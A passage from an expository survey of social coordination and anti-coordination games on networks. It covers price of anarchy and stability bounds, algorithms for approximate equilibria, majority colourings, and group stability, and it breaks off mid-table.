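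If the players stand in a line, there are fewer links than players, so the price of anarchy with equal sharing is below 3 however many options there are. A planar network, which can be drawn without links crossing, has fewer than three links per player, so the bound is 4 + 3γ, or 7 with equal sharing. If all n players are linked to each other, the density is (n−1)/2 and the bound with equal sharing is n. For the ten firms choosing a location, the bound is therefore 10, compared with a true ratio of 9.1. The ratio would reach 10 if there were an eleventh place that every firm valued as much as its own favourite. Kleer and Schäfer show that own values and gains can be chosen in a similar way to reach the bound on any network with equal sharing.

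Other results concern random networks with equal sharing, in which each pair of players is linked with the same probability. If the average number of partners stays fixed as the network grows, the price of anarchy almost certainly stays below a constant. If the probability of a link stays fixed instead, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to m, because the network almost certainly contains enough couples, and enough links between them, to repeat the example above. These results are for the worst case, in which an adversary sets the gains after seeing the network, so they don't measure how bad equilibria are for typical gains.

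The density bound is not useful when the imbalance is large. If one partner receives all of a gain, γ is infinite and only the bound of m remains.

### Restricted options

Rahn and Schäfer find that the price of anarchy is unbounded in their model because players' options can be restricted. Suppose each player can choose only a common option or a private one that nobody else has, and that nobody has own values. If all choose their private options, everyone gets zero. A player who moves alone to the common option still gets zero, so this is an equilibrium. If all chose the common option, they would collect every joint gain in the game. Apt and colleagues point out that options can be set up this way on any network.

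In the main model this outcome would not be an equilibrium, because a player could join a neighbour on the neighbour's private option. Both proofs above rely on that move. With restricted options, a player who picks at random between her two permitted options cannot match a neighbour who is on a private one. Small own values for the private options would make the ratio finite, but it could still be arbitrarily large.

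Rahn and Schäfer also prove that no rule for sharing the gains lowers the price of anarchy in general. No rule helps in the example because there is nothing to share when all players are on private options, and a player who moves alone creates no gains. Two neighbours who moved together would escape this equilibrium, and the bounds are much better when groups can do this.

### When the best equilibrium is also poor

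The three couples would stay at a common option if someone moved them there once. In other games, every equilibrium has low welfare. Anshelevich and Sekar give an example with m players and m options. Player 1 has an own value of r for option 1 and none for the other options, and she gains r from each player who matches her. Every other player j has an own value of 2ε for option j and gains ε from matching player 1, where ε is very small.

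If everyone chooses option 1, player 1 gets mr and the others get ε each. But every other player prefers her own option, which gives her at least 2ε whatever player 1 does. Once the others have left option 1, player 1 gets r wherever she goes, either from her own value for option 1 or from matching one player elsewhere. This gives m equilibria, the best of which has welfare r + (2m−1)ε. With three options, r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the best equilibrium has welfare 1.05 and the optimum is 3.02, a ratio of about 2.9 that approaches 3 as ε shrinks. So the price of stability, like the price of anarchy, can be as high as m.

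The losses come from players who have very little to gain or lose. Each of them gains 0.01 by leaving and reduces player 1's utility by 1. Leaving doubles their own utility, so the optimum is a 2-approximate equilibrium. If their own values were lowered from 2ε to 1.01ε, they would still leave, and the exact equilibria would still lose almost two thirds of the welfare. But the optimum would then be a 1.01-approximate equilibrium, so no welfare need be lost if possible improvements of 1% are tolerated.

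Anshelevich and Sekar conclude that a planner who can limit the number of options will get good equilibria. But the bound then compares an equilibrium with the optimum of the smaller game, which may be lower than the original optimum because some players may have lost their favourite options.

### The best equilibrium with equal sharing

The example depends on a very high imbalance, which is 100 when ε is 0.01. Anshelevich and Sekar prove that with equal sharing, the price of stability is at most 2 − 1/m, where m is the number of options. So the best equilibrium has at least two thirds of the optimal welfare when there are two options, and more than half for any number of options.

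The proof uses the potential function. Let A(s) be the sum of the own values that players get in outcome s, and P(s) the sum of the joint gains of the pairs that match. Welfare is u = A + P and the potential is Φ = A + P/2, so u = 2Φ − A. Now start from the optimum s\* and let players make beneficial switches until they reach an equilibrium s. The potential can only have risen, so

$$u(s)=2\Phi(s)-A(s)\;\ge\;2\Phi(s^*)-A(s)=u(s^*)+A(s^*)-A(s).$$

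This already gives a factor of 2, because A(s\*) is nonnegative and A(s) is at most u(s). To improve this factor, we need to know that own values make up a reasonable part of the optimum.

Let $A_T$ be the total if every player received the own value of her favourite option, and $P_T$ the total of all joint gains. Some option has own values that add up to at least $A_T/m$. If everyone chose it, welfare would be at least $A_T/m + P_T$. The optimum is at least as good as this, and it cannot get more than $P_T$ from matching, so A(s\*) must be at least $A_T/m$. That is at least A(s)/m, since no outcome has own values above $A_T$. Putting this into the inequality gives

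$$u(s)\;\ge\;u(s^*)-\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)A(s)\;\ge\;u(s^*)-\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)u(s),$$

and therefore u(s\*) ≤ (2 − 1/m) u(s).

The proof bounds welfare at every equilibrium that players can reach from the optimum by beneficial switches, in any order, and not just at the best equilibrium. If a planner can put the players at the optimum once but must then let them choose freely, they will keep at least a fraction 1/(2 − 1/m) of the optimal welfare.

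To show that the bound is tight, Anshelevich and Sekar use m players who each have a different favourite option, worth r + ε to them, and value no other option. When one central player and any other player choose the same option, they split a gain of 2r equally. No other pair gains from matching. With m = 3 and r = 1, players who stay on their favourites get a little over 1 each, for a welfare of about 3. If the other two join the central player at her favourite, she gets about 3 and they get 1 each, for a welfare of about 5. But each of them would get ε more from her own favourite, so both go back, and the only equilibrium has all three apart. As ε shrinks, the ratio of the two welfares approaches 5/3, which is 2 − 1/3.

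As before, the players who leave gain very little, so the optimum is an approximate equilibrium with a stability factor just above 1. Other games need a larger factor, such as 1.2 for the two firms, but with equal sharing a factor of 2 is always enough. Rahn and Schäfer prove that when partners receive equal payoffs, welfare rises whenever a player more than doubles her utility by switching. This is because her old partners lose exactly as much as she had been getting from them, so the total loss is at most twice her old utility. Since welfare cannot rise above the optimum, no player there can more than double her utility by switching. The same reasoning gives a factor of 1 + γ when the imbalance is γ. So with equal sharing, a planner loses no welfare if players ignore any improvement up to a doubling, though finding the optimum may be hard.

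The bound of 2 on the price of stability still holds when options are restricted, because the potential function does not depend on which options are available. The tighter bound of 2 − 1/m requires an option that everybody can choose. Restricted options can make the worst equilibrium arbitrarily bad when partners share equally, but the best equilibrium still has at least half the optimal welfare.

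### Discrete preference games

Chierichetti and colleagues call their cost model a discrete preference game. Let $f_i$ be player i's favourite option, d(k,l) the distance between two options, which measures how different they are, and λ the weight that players put on their own preference. Player i's cost is

$$c_i(s)=\lambda\, d(f_i,s_i)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{j\text{ linked to }i} d(s_i,s_j).$$

The price of anarchy is unbounded for every λ below 1. Suppose two linked firms both prefer standard A, λ is 1/2, and the distance between A and B is 1. If both use B, each has a cost of 0.5. A firm that switched to A alone would still have a cost of 0.5, because it would then differ from its partner. Both using B is therefore an equilibrium with a total cost of 1, while both using A has a total cost of 0. A higher λ only requires more players. With λ = 0.9, ten players who are all linked to each other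 can be stuck on an option that none of them likes. Chierichetti and colleagues compare this to a standard that no firm wants, or a superstition that everyone professes.

*Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (2013) gives the same kind of example for people with two possible opinions and contrasts it with a bound of 9/8 for the game where opinions can be any number.

The infinite ratio comes partly from measuring costs instead of utilities. Suppose each of these two firms values A at 0.5 and B at 0, and gains 0.5 from matching, so that its utility is 1 minus its cost. Total welfare is then 1 if both use B and 2 if both use A, so the price of anarchy is 2. The equilibrium is one unit worse than the optimum under both measures, but the utility ratio compares that loss with the welfare at equilibrium, while the cost ratio compares it with the cost at the optimum, which is zero here.

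The price of stability is at most 2 in discrete preference games because disagreement between two players counts twice in the total cost but once in the potential, so the outcome with the lowest potential costs at most twice the optimum. With two options, the largest possible price of stability is 3/2 when measured in utilities under equal sharing, but the price of stability measured in costs can come arbitrarily close to 2.

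How close it comes depends on λ in an odd way. Chierichetti and colleagues show that with two options the price of stability is exactly 1 if λ is at most 1/2 or equal to 2/3. For other values above 1/2, its maximum is

$$2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}-1\right\rceil\cdot\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This bound is about 1.92 at λ = 0.51, falls to 1 at 2/3, and jumps back to nearly 2 just above 2/3. At λ = 0.75 it is 1.33, and at 0.76 it is 1.89. The worst case is a central player who prefers B and has several neighbours who prefer A. In the optimum she uses A, but if there are slightly too few neighbours to persuade her, she uses B and they are all worse off. The jumps occur because the number of neighbours is a whole number. At λ = 2/3, for instance, she would use B when A would give higher total welfare only if the number of neighbours lay strictly between 1 and 2.

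The favourable result for λ up to 1/2 therefore depends on all links having the same strength. If two firms with different favourites had a link of strength just over half of λ/(1−λ), agreeing would be optimal, but they would stay apart. If link strengths can be chosen freely, such pairs bring the price of stability close to 2 for any λ between 0 and 1.

With more than two options, the price of stability depends on the distances between them. It is still 1 for any rational λ up to 1/2 if the options form a tree and distance is the number of steps between them. Parties on a left-right spectrum form a tree, since a line is a tree, and so do college subjects grouped into fields. A player's best response is a weighted median of her favourite and her neighbours' options. The choice that minimizes total cost is also a weighted median, but with each neighbour counted twice. Chierichetti and colleagues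 prove that when λ is at most 1/2, the two sets of medians always share at least one option. So if a player can gain by leaving an optimum, she can move to a best response that doesn't raise the total cost. Each such move lowers the potential, so the optimum with the lowest potential is an equilibrium.

When the options form a cycle, an equilibrium may not minimise the total cost. Suppose the cycle has 31 options and λ is 1/2. A player's favourite is ten steps from option B in one direction and ten steps from option C in the other, so B and C are eleven steps apart. One of her neighbours always chooses B and the other always chooses C. Her cost is 10 if she chooses her favourite and 10.5 if she chooses B, so she stays with her favourite, although moving to B would lower the total cost from 20 to 16. The ratio of the total cost at equilibrium to the minimum total cost approaches 4/3 on larger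 cycles, and more complicated distances bring it close to 2.

Whether the price of anarchy is unbounded also depends on how neighbours' influence adds up. *Local Aggregation in Preference Games* (Fanelli and Fotakis, 2020) studies players who respond only to a summary of their neighbours' choices, such as a poll. The price of anarchy can still be unbounded when λ is between 0 and 1/2, but it is bounded when λ is above 1/2. Above 1/2, if all the favourites are available and distances obey the triangle inequality, each player chooses her favourite, because the summary never has enough weight to pull her away. In the original game, enough neighbours can pull a player away from her favourite at any λ below 1.

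### Coordination when players can only reach those nearby

All these bounds concern outcomes that are stable once reached. Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026), in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, ask how well players can reach coordination if they can only communicate with people close to them in the network. Their players have no preference between two equivalent actions, such as two possible weekly days of rest, and only want to match their neighbours. Everyone choosing the same action is both an equilibrium and the optimum, so the price of stability is 1. Coordination is difficult because nothing distinguishes one action from the other and no message travels further than r steps.

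Hutchcroft and colleagues consider strategies that work the same way if the names of the two actions are swapped. Each player first sends messages to players within r steps and then chooses an action. Inefficiency is twice the share of links whose two players choose different actions, so it is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 on average if everyone chooses by tossing a coin.

Near-perfect coordination is possible if one can divide the network into communities of radius at most r with few links between them. Each community has a leader, who picks an action at random and privately tells the members, and they all follow. A player on the border has no reason to deviate, because she knows what her own community will do and can only guess about the neighboring one. If a share ε of all links run between communities, the expected inefficiency is at most ε, since half of those links will match by chance.

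On a long line, communities of 2r + 1 players give an inefficiency of 1/(2r+1). With r = 10, about 2.4% of links fail to match. On a square grid the inefficiency is 1/(r+1). Planar networks in which no player has many neighbours also allow near-efficient coordination once r is large enough. Networks with this property are called amenable. If leaders can only send messages that everyone nearby can read, a border player might prefer to follow the neighbouring leader, and the guarantee worsens by a factor equal to the largest number of neighbours any player has.

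On other networks, near-efficient coordination is impossible. In a network that branches like a tree, at least as many links leave a community as it has members, however large the community is. The same problem arises in large random networks where players have more than one neighbour on average, and in many "small-world" models of social networks. Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that no other method of local coordination avoids this problem, even if players follow instructions against their interests.

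The proof uses the influence that each nearby player's messages and random choices have on a given player's action. If two neighbours nearly always choose the same action, nearly the same players must influence them. Each player then picks a leader at random, with probabilities given by these influences, and these picks can be correlated so that neighbours usually pick the same leader. Players with the same leader form a community. Any successful method of coordinating therefore yields a division into communities with few links between them, so a network without such a division has no successful method.

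The numerical guarantee is weak. If some method achieves an inefficiency of ε, then by the theorem one can divide the network so that at most a fraction √(8ε) of links run between communities. So if every division cuts at least half the links, inefficiency must be at least 1/32, which means at least 1.6% of links fail to match. The true loss may be much larger, but the theorem does not prove that it is.

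Kleer and Schäfer show that the low density of sparse random networks bounds the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare, whatever the players' own values. But this bound still allows a substantial loss, and in the present analysis, players on such networks cannot avoid one without some signal that reaches the whole network, even when they all want the same thing.

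## Algorithms that reach an approximate equilibrium

Some social coordination games have no exact equilibrium, and in others even the best equilibrium loses most of the optimal welfare. Anshelevich and Sekar address both problems with a procedure that starts all players on the same option and lets each leave it once. The procedure always finds a 1.618-approximate equilibrium. If partners split their gains fairly evenly, a version of it also guarantees a reasonable share of the optimal welfare.

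### The one-shot procedure

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a starting option and a threshold α of at least 1, and put every player on the starting option.
2. Look for a player who is still there and could multiply her utility by α or more by switching. Move her to her best response, where she then has to stay.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is no such player.

Each player may move only once, so n players make at most n moves. This rule prevents cycles, but it also means that the procedure doesn't describe what the players would do if left alone. It is better seen as a way for a planner to find an outcome worth proposing.

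The players who never moved cannot gain a factor of α by moving, since otherwise the procedure would have continued.

Now take a player who did move, and let u be her utility just after her move. At that moment, no other option offered her more than u, and the starting option offered her at most u/α. Every later move is also away from the starting option, so nobody leaves her new option and her final utility is at least u.

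Suppose that at the end she considers some other option k. The players on k either were already there when she moved, or were still on the starting option. Her own value for k and her gains from the first group add up to at most u. Her gains from the second group are at most u/α, because she was sharing the starting option with all of them just before she left. Option k therefore offers her at most

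$$u+\frac{u}{\alpha}=\Big(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)u.$$

The starting option offers her even less, at most u/α, because it has only lost players since she moved. So no player can multiply her utility by more than

$$\max\Big(\alpha,\;1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big).$$

A higher threshold weakens the guarantee for the players who stayed and strengthens it for those who moved. The factor is 2 when α = 1, because of the players who moved, and also 2 when α = 2, because of those who stayed. It is smallest when the two expressions are equal, which happens when α² = α + 1. The best α is therefore the golden ratio, (1+√5)/2, or about 1.618.

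The procedure can do this badly even in very easy games. A single player whose starting option is worth 1 and whose favourite is worth 1.6 stays where she is. A player who moves can also regret it. Suppose player 1 gets 1 on the starting option, all of it from matching player 2, and values options 2 and 3 at 1.618 each. Player 2 only cares about option 3. If player 1 moves first and picks option 2, player 2 then goes to option 3, where player 1 could now get 2.618, which is 1.618 times what she has. Both games have exact equilibria, so the bound reflects a limitation of the procedure rather than how unstable the game is.

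### What the proof assumes

The key step is to show that a player can gain at most u/α from players who leave the starting option after her. This bound holds because she shared that option with them and still chose to leave. If some players could not choose the starting option, she might never have shared an option with them, and nothing would limit what she could later gain from them on another option.

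This is why the guarantee does not carry over to games with restricted options, where for some games no α is large enough. In the three-player ring that shows this, no option is open to every player. The same is true of the nine-player game without an equilibrium that Apt and colleagues construct, so in both games the players cannot all start with the same option.

The stability proof, however, requires only that the starting option be open to everyone. In the restricted ring with values of 99 for matching, 10 for a player's favourite and 1 for her other option, some player can always increase her payoff tenfold by switching. If we add a fourth option that everybody may choose and nobody values, the players can all choose it and get 99 each. A player who left would get at most 10, so this is an exact equilibrium.

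The proof also assumes that a partner's company is worth the same on every option. Otherwise the partners a player left behind could be worth far more to her on option k than on the starting option. The proof also needs a group of partners to be worth at most the sum of what each is worth separately. No gain may be negative, because a player who has moved would then lose when a partner with a negative gain joins her.

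The way partners split their gains plays no role. The factor of 1.618 holds even if one partner gets everything.

### The ring of three

In the three-player ring that has no exact equilibrium, each player values her favourite option at √2 and gains 1 from matching the next player. Suppose α = 1.618 and all three players start on option 1.

| Player | Utility on option 1 | Best alternative | Factor |
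|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.414 | 1 | below 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.414 | below 1 |

No player reaches the threshold, so the procedure ends without any moves. Player 2 could still improve her utility by a factor of √2, the smallest factor this game allows. Welfare is 5.414, the optimum. The players get all three joint gains only if they all match, and otherwise welfare is at most 4.828.

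Lowering the threshold to α = 1.4 reduces welfare to 4.828 here without making the outcome more stable. Player 2 switches to option 2, player 1 follows her, and player 3, now alone, switches to option 3. Player 2 can then raise her payoff from 1.414 to 2 by joining player 3.

### Three options

For games with three options, Anshelevich and Sekar give a different algorithm that lowers the factor to √2. It uses the two-pass procedure that finds an exact equilibrium when there are two options.

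The algorithm starts with all players on options 1 and 2 and runs the two-pass procedure, after which nobody wants to switch between those two. If moving to option 3 would then multiply some player's utility by at least √2, she moves there permanently, and the two-pass procedure runs again for the players left on options 1 and 2. This repeats until nobody can gain a factor of √2 by moving to option 3. At most n players move to option 3, so the two-pass procedure runs at most n + 1 times. Each run takes at most 2n moves, so the algorithm takes at most 2n² + 3n moves in total.

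At the end, the players on options 1 and 2 have nothing to gain from each other's option and less than a factor of √2 to gain from option 3. That leaves the players on option 3. Let u be such a player's utility when she arrived. She had been on the better of options 1 and 2, so each of the two offered her at most u/√2 at that time. The remaining players may since have moved back and forth between options 1 and 2, but no new ones have joined them. Even if they all ended up on option 1, it could offer her no more than the two options did together:

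$$\frac{u}{\sqrt2}+\frac{u}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,u.$$

Her utility on option 3 is still at least u, so she can't gain more than a factor of √2 either. With a general threshold β, the same argument gives a factor equal to the larger of β and 2/β, which is smallest when β = √2. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor for every three-option game, because no outcome in the ring of three has one.

### The gap for four or more options

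The lower limit of √2 still holds if the ring has a fourth option that nobody values, because a player who chose it would get at most 1 and could get at least √2 by switching to her favourite. The same limit therefore applies to any number of options from three upwards. The one-shot procedure always achieves a factor of 1.618, so the best factor for four or more options lies between √2 and 1.618. No later work seems to have narrowed this range.

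The three-option algorithm has no obvious extension to four options. It would have to keep the players on the first three options stable among themselves, but a game with three options may not have an exact equilibrium. Even if it did, a player on the fourth option might find all the players from the other three gathered on a single option. The bound would then be the larger of β and 3/β, which is at best √3, or about 1.73, already worse than 1.618.

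### How much welfare the procedure keeps

The welfare guarantee depends on where the players start. Anshelevich and Sekar start all players at the option with the highest total own value, which gives a starting welfare of at least $A_T/m + P_T$, where $A_T$ is again the total own value of all players' favourites and $P_T$ is the total of all joint gains. The ten firms choosing a location would start at the optimum and stay there, so the procedure avoids the bad equilibrium in which they scatter.

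In other games some players do leave, and two different bounds limit the damage.

The first bound concerns own values. A player who moves gets at least the own value of her favourite, because she could have gone there. A player who stays gets at least $1/\alpha$ of that value, or she would have moved. Final welfare is therefore at least $A_T/\alpha$.

The second bound concerns the gains from matching. When a player leaves the starting option, she breaks up her pairs with everyone still there. Her own share of each joint gain is at least 1/(γ+1) of the whole, where γ is the imbalance. Her new utility is at least α times her old one, so it makes up for at least a fraction α/(γ+1) of the joint gains that her move destroys. It also more than covers her lost own value. Each pair breaks up only once, so final welfare is at least

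$$\frac{A_T}{m}+\frac{\alpha}{\gamma+1}\,P_T.$$

A low threshold gives a better bound when players' own values matter most, and a high threshold gives a better one when matching matters more. Anshelevich and Sekar therefore run the procedure twice from the same start, with thresholds α and 1/(α−1), and keep the outcome with the higher welfare. For α between 1.618 and 2, both runs produce an α-approximate equilibrium. In the second run, a player who moved can gain at most a factor of 1 + (α−1) = α, and a player who stayed can gain at most a factor of 1/(α−1), which is no more than α in this range.

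The second run has a welfare of at least $(\alpha-1)A_T$. The worst case is a game in which both runs have the same guarantee. Since the optimum cannot exceed $A_T + P_T$, solving for that case gives a guaranteed share of the optimum of

$$\frac{\alpha-1}{1+\frac{\gamma+1}{\alpha}\big(\alpha-1-\frac1m\big)}\qquad\text{if }\gamma+1\le\alpha m.$$

If the imbalance is larger than that, the guarantee is the larger of α/(γ+1) and (α−1)/(m+α−2). These formulas give the following shares:

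| Imbalance γ | α = 1.618, four options | α = 1.618, very many options | α = 2, four options | α = 2, very many options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 35% | 57% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 29% | 47% | 40% |
| 10 | 17% | 12% | 25% | 15% |

The guarantee rises almost linearly between the two values of α. With equal sharing and very many options, it is 42% at α = 1.8. So under equal sharing, a planner who can get players to pass up gains of 100% instead of 62% can guarantee about 15 percentage points more of the optimum.

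With equal sharing and α = 2, the formula becomes 1/(2 − 1/m), the same share that the best exact equilibrium is guaranteed to have. The procedure achieves this share in at most 2n moves, without having to find that equilibrium.

### Why imbalance lowers the guarantee

A player decides whether to leave based on her own share of the joint gain, while the planner cares about the total. If the split is equal and a player doubles her utility by leaving, her gain covers her partners' loss. If she was getting only a tenth of what they were, doubling her utility covers little of their loss.

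The example with a price of stability close to m shows how much welfare the algorithm can lose. With three options, everyone starts on option 1, which has the highest total own value, and welfare is at its optimum of 3.02. Two of the players get only 0.01 each there and could get 0.02 from their favourites. This doubling is exactly the threshold factor for α = 2, so both leave, and welfare drops to 1.04. The second run has a lower threshold and reaches at most about 1.05. The result is about 35% of the optimum, close to the guaranteed third.

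If their favourites were worth 0.0199 instead of 0.02, neither player would reach the threshold, and the first run would keep the whole optimum. The guarantee can be far below what is achievable in a particular game, and a planner who tries several thresholds and starting options may do much better with little extra computation.

Anshelevich and Sekar conclude that running their algorithm is always preferable to letting the players choose for themselves. The bounds don't quite support this. When the imbalance is very large, the guarantee at α = 2 is 1/m, the same as for the worst exact equilibrium, but at α = 1.618 with four options it is 17%, compared with 25% for the worst exact equilibrium. These are also only guarantees, so in a particular game, free play might end in an equilibrium that is better than the algorithm's outcome.

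With equal sharing and α = 2, a different approach guarantees at least 85% of the optimal welfare, compared with the 50% that the one-shot procedure guarantees when there are many options. Finding the optimum is NP-hard when there are three or more options, but Anshelevich and Sekar show that an existing algorithm can find, in polynomial time, an outcome with at least 85% of the optimal welfare. That outcome may be unstable, so we then let players switch whenever they can more than double their utility. Rahn and Schäfer proved that every such switch raises welfare, so the switching must end, and it ends in a 2-approximate equilibrium that still has at least 85% of the optimal welfare.

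The number of switches might be very large, and the argument fails if the factor is below 2 or the sharing is unequal. The one-shot procedure is more useful in those cases, or when speed matters.

### Groups that are worth more than their members

So far a player's gains from different partners have simply added up. A team with complementary skills may be worth much more to a member than the separate contributions of her colleagues. If there is no limit to this, there are games for which no stability factor is large enough, so Anshelevich and Sekar limit it with a number r of at least 1. If S and T are two groups a player might join, she may get at most r times as much from both together as the sum of what she gets from each:

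$$u_i(S\cup T)\;\le\;r\,\big(u_i(S)+u_i(T)\big).$$

The main model satisfies this with r = 1. So do games with diminishing returns, where each additional partner adds less than the one before.

The one-shot procedure still works, and only one step of the proof changes. At the end, a player who moved may look at an option that holds both the players who were there when she moved and some who were then on the starting option. The first group offered her at most u and the second at most u/α. Together they can now offer her up to r(1 + 1/α)u. Players who stayed can again gain less than a factor of α. The best threshold is the one that makes the two bounds equal:

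$$\alpha=r\Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\tfrac12\Big(r+\sqrt{r(r+4)}\Big).$$

This bound is again 1.618 when r = 1, rises to 2.73 when r = 2 and 10.92 when r = 10, and always stays below r + 1. If a group can be worth ten times as much as its parts, the players may have to pass up an elevenfold improvement. No realistic switching cost would stop them from taking it, so the bound is reassuring only when synergy is mild.

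Anshelevich and Sekar leave open whether a factor that grows more slowly than r is possible. Their counterexample, in which some player can always gain a factor of c, does not rule one out. A player in it gets c from choosing her second-best option alone, c from sharing her worst option with both others, and c³ from sharing her second-best option with one particular partner, so r is at least c³/(2c), or c²/2. For c = 10, no factor below 10 is possible in the example, while the factor the procedure guarantees is at least about 51.

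### Players who want to differ

The one-shot procedure relies on players never losing when others join them. In many situations they do lose, such as when firms choose which product to sell or employees choose which skill to learn. *Computing Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Digraph k-Coloring Games* (Carosi, Flammini and Monaco, 2017) studies approximate equilibria in such a game. Each player has a set of rivals, who need not regard her as a rival. She chooses one of k options, and her payoff is the number of rivals who choose a different one.

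The proof for the one-shot procedure fails here because a player's rivals may follow her after she moves, which can lower her utility. The common starting point also does not help, because every player's payoff there is zero, which puts no limit on what players could gain elsewhere.

If rivalry is always mutual, an exact equilibrium exists, and letting each player move once can still lead to good welfare. *On the Performance of Mildly Greedy Players in k-Coloring Games* (Bilò, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when every player responds once, in turn, from any starting outcome. With two options, welfare can end up arbitrarily far below the optimum if players respond to any improvement, but it is at least a third of the optimum if they move only when they can more than double their payoff. With five options, welfare is at least 60% of the optimum when players respond to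 any improvement. This guarantee stays the same if they require their payoff to grow by a factor of up to about 1.4, then falls, reaching 44% if they require it to double. The final outcome need not be stable.

When rivalry is one-way, a game with two options may have no α-approximate equilibrium for any α. For example, three players might form a ring in which each player's only rival is the next. They cannot all differ from their rivals, because two options cannot alternate around a ring of odd length. At least one player therefore gets a payoff of 0 and could get 1 by switching, which is an infinite improvement. By contrast, a social coordination game with two options always has an exact equilibrium.

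More options help, but Carosi and colleagues show that there may be no exact equilibrium as long as there are fewer options than players. In an example with four players and three options, A's rivals are B and X, B's rivals are A and X, Y's rivals are A and B, and X's only rival is Y. With three options, A and B can always differ from both of their rivals, so in an equilibrium A, B and X must all choose different options. Y avoids A and B by choosing the same option as X, and X then wants to switch. Kun, Powers and Reyzin (2013), in *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings*, had already proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a game has an equilibrium.

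Carosi and colleagues offer three algorithms. The simplest uses three options and ensures that every player with a rival chooses differently from at least one rival. It follows the links from player to rival until it reaches a dead end or closes a ring, then alternates two options along those links. If the ring has an odd number of players, one of them gets the third option. A player with d rivals gets a payoff of at least 1 and could get at most d, so the stability factor is the largest number of rivals any player has, which is a poor guarantee if some player has hundreds.

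The next algorithm gives every player a random option. If some player shares hers with too many rivals, it draws new options at random and repeats. This works for any fixed number k of options, including two, as long as every player has at least roughly on the order of log n rivals. When players have many more rivals than that, the factor approaches k/(k−1), which is 2 for two options and 1.5 for three.

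The last algorithm gets within any chosen ε of an exact equilibrium but needs many options. It first treats all rivalry as mutual and finds an equilibrium of that simpler game with about 3(1+ε)/ε options. It accepts the result for the players who have at least a third of their links going out, and starts again with new options for the rest. Each round removes at least half of the remaining links, so the total for n players is at most about (6(1+ε)/ε) log n options. For ε = 0.1 and a thousand players, this is around 660 options, compared with the thousand needed to give each player her own.

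### A constant factor from majority colourings

*Digraph k-Coloring Games* (D'Ascenzo, D'Emidio and colleagues, 2024), a later version of this work, still lists as an open question whether a constant stability factor is possible on every directed network. Graph-colouring theorems that mathematicians had proved several years earlier, for other reasons, imply that it is possible when there are at least three options.

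A majority colouring colours the points of a directed network so that each point shares its colour with at most half of the points it links to. In the game, this means every player differs from at least half of her rivals. She could at best differ from all of them, so switching can at most double her payoff. A majority colouring is therefore a 2-approximate equilibrium.

*Majority Colourings of Digraphs* (2016) contains a short proof that four colours are always enough for every player to share her colour with at most half of her rivals. The algorithm puts the players in a line, in any order. It goes from left to right and gives each player a first label, 0 or 1, choosing one that at most half of her rivals to the left have. It then goes from right to left and gives each player a second label in the same way, based on her rivals to the right. Each player's colour is her pair of labels, so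 there are four possible colours. A rival on the left can share a player's colour only if he shares her first label, and at most half of those on the left do. The same holds for the second label and the rivals on the right, so at most half of all her rivals share her colour.

This takes only two passes through the players and works for any network. If more than four options are available, the players can ignore all but four, and the factor is still at most 2.

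Anholcer, Bosek and Grytczuk (2016) proved in *Majority choosability of digraphs* that, with three options, some colouring has every player sharing her option with at most two thirds of her rivals. Each player then differs from at least a third of her rivals, so the colouring is a 3-approximate equilibrium. Mathematicians conjecture that three colours are enough for a majority colouring, but *Fractional majority coloring of digraphs* (2026) still treats this as open. A proof would reduce the factor for three options to 2.

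A theorem in *Linear Bound for Majority Colourings of Digraphs* (2017) covers any number of options. With k of them, there is always an outcome in which each player shares her option with at most a fraction 2/k of her rivals. Her payoff is then at least 1 − 2/k of the most she could have, so the stability factor is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-2/k}=\frac{k}{k-2}.$$

This factor is 3 for three options, 2 for four and 1.25 for ten. For two options it is infinite, and must be, because of the odd rings. A factor of 1.1 needs 22 options for any number of players, compared with the roughly 660 needed for a thousand players above. The theorem also holds if each player has her own list of k permitted options. Restricting options can make approximate equilibria impossible when players want to match. It does much less harm when they want to differ, because a rival who picks an option that a player cannot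 choose never conflicts with her.

Limiting how many rivals share a player's option can't give a much better result. With 2k options, it is always possible to ensure that at most 1/k of each player's rivals share her option, but *Generalised Majority Colourings of Digraphs* (2017) describes networks where this takes at least 2k − 1. More stable outcomes may still exist, since a player who shares her option with many rivals may have no better option to switch to.

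In practice, simple best responses may work better than any of the algorithms from the game-theory papers. D'Ascenzo and colleagues tested their three algorithms on artificial and real networks of many sizes. The first two often did little better than assigning options at random. The third needed far fewer options than its worst-case bound suggests. They then tried picking a dissatisfied player at random, letting her switch to her best option, and repeating. This procedure has no worst-case guarantee and may never stop, but in most of their tests it reached an exact equilibrium, even on large networks.

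## Stability against groups that move together

In a pure equilibrium, nobody gains by moving alone, but several players may gain by moving together. The ten firms that each sit in their favourite place are in equilibrium with a welfare of 10, although they could reach 91. Two firms could start moving the group towards a better outcome by both joining a third firm at its place, where each would have two neighbours and get 2 instead of 1.

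When options are restricted, players can be stuck with a payoff of zero. This happens when each player has a private option and a common one, and all choose their private ones. No player gains by switching alone, but any two linked players would both gain by switching to the common option together.

Rahn and Schäfer study the *α-approximate k-equilibrium*, an outcome in which no group of at most k players can change strategies together so that every member's utility grows by a factor of more than α. With k = 1 this is an approximate Nash equilibrium, and with k equal to the number of players n it is an approximate strong equilibrium. An increase in a group's total utility does not by itself break the equilibrium, because players cannot compensate each other.

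### Two options and three

With two options, a strong equilibrium always exists, however unequally partners share. Anshelevich and Sekar start everyone on option 1 and let a group leave for option 2 whenever all its members gain. They stop when no such group is left.

No group of players would then go back to option 1 together, because the member who left earliest would not gain. Just before she left, the rest of the group and everyone now on option 1 were there, so going back would give her at most what she had then. She left because option 2 was better, and option 2 has only gained players since. The joint move also fails if other players leave option 1 at the same time, because at least one of them would not gain even if nobody left option 2.

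With three options this can fail, even under equal sharing. Anshelevich and Sekar give an example with five players in which, whatever the outcome, either one player gains by moving alone or two gain by moving together. Three players are already enough. Let each match be worth 2 to both partners, and let the own values be as follows:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
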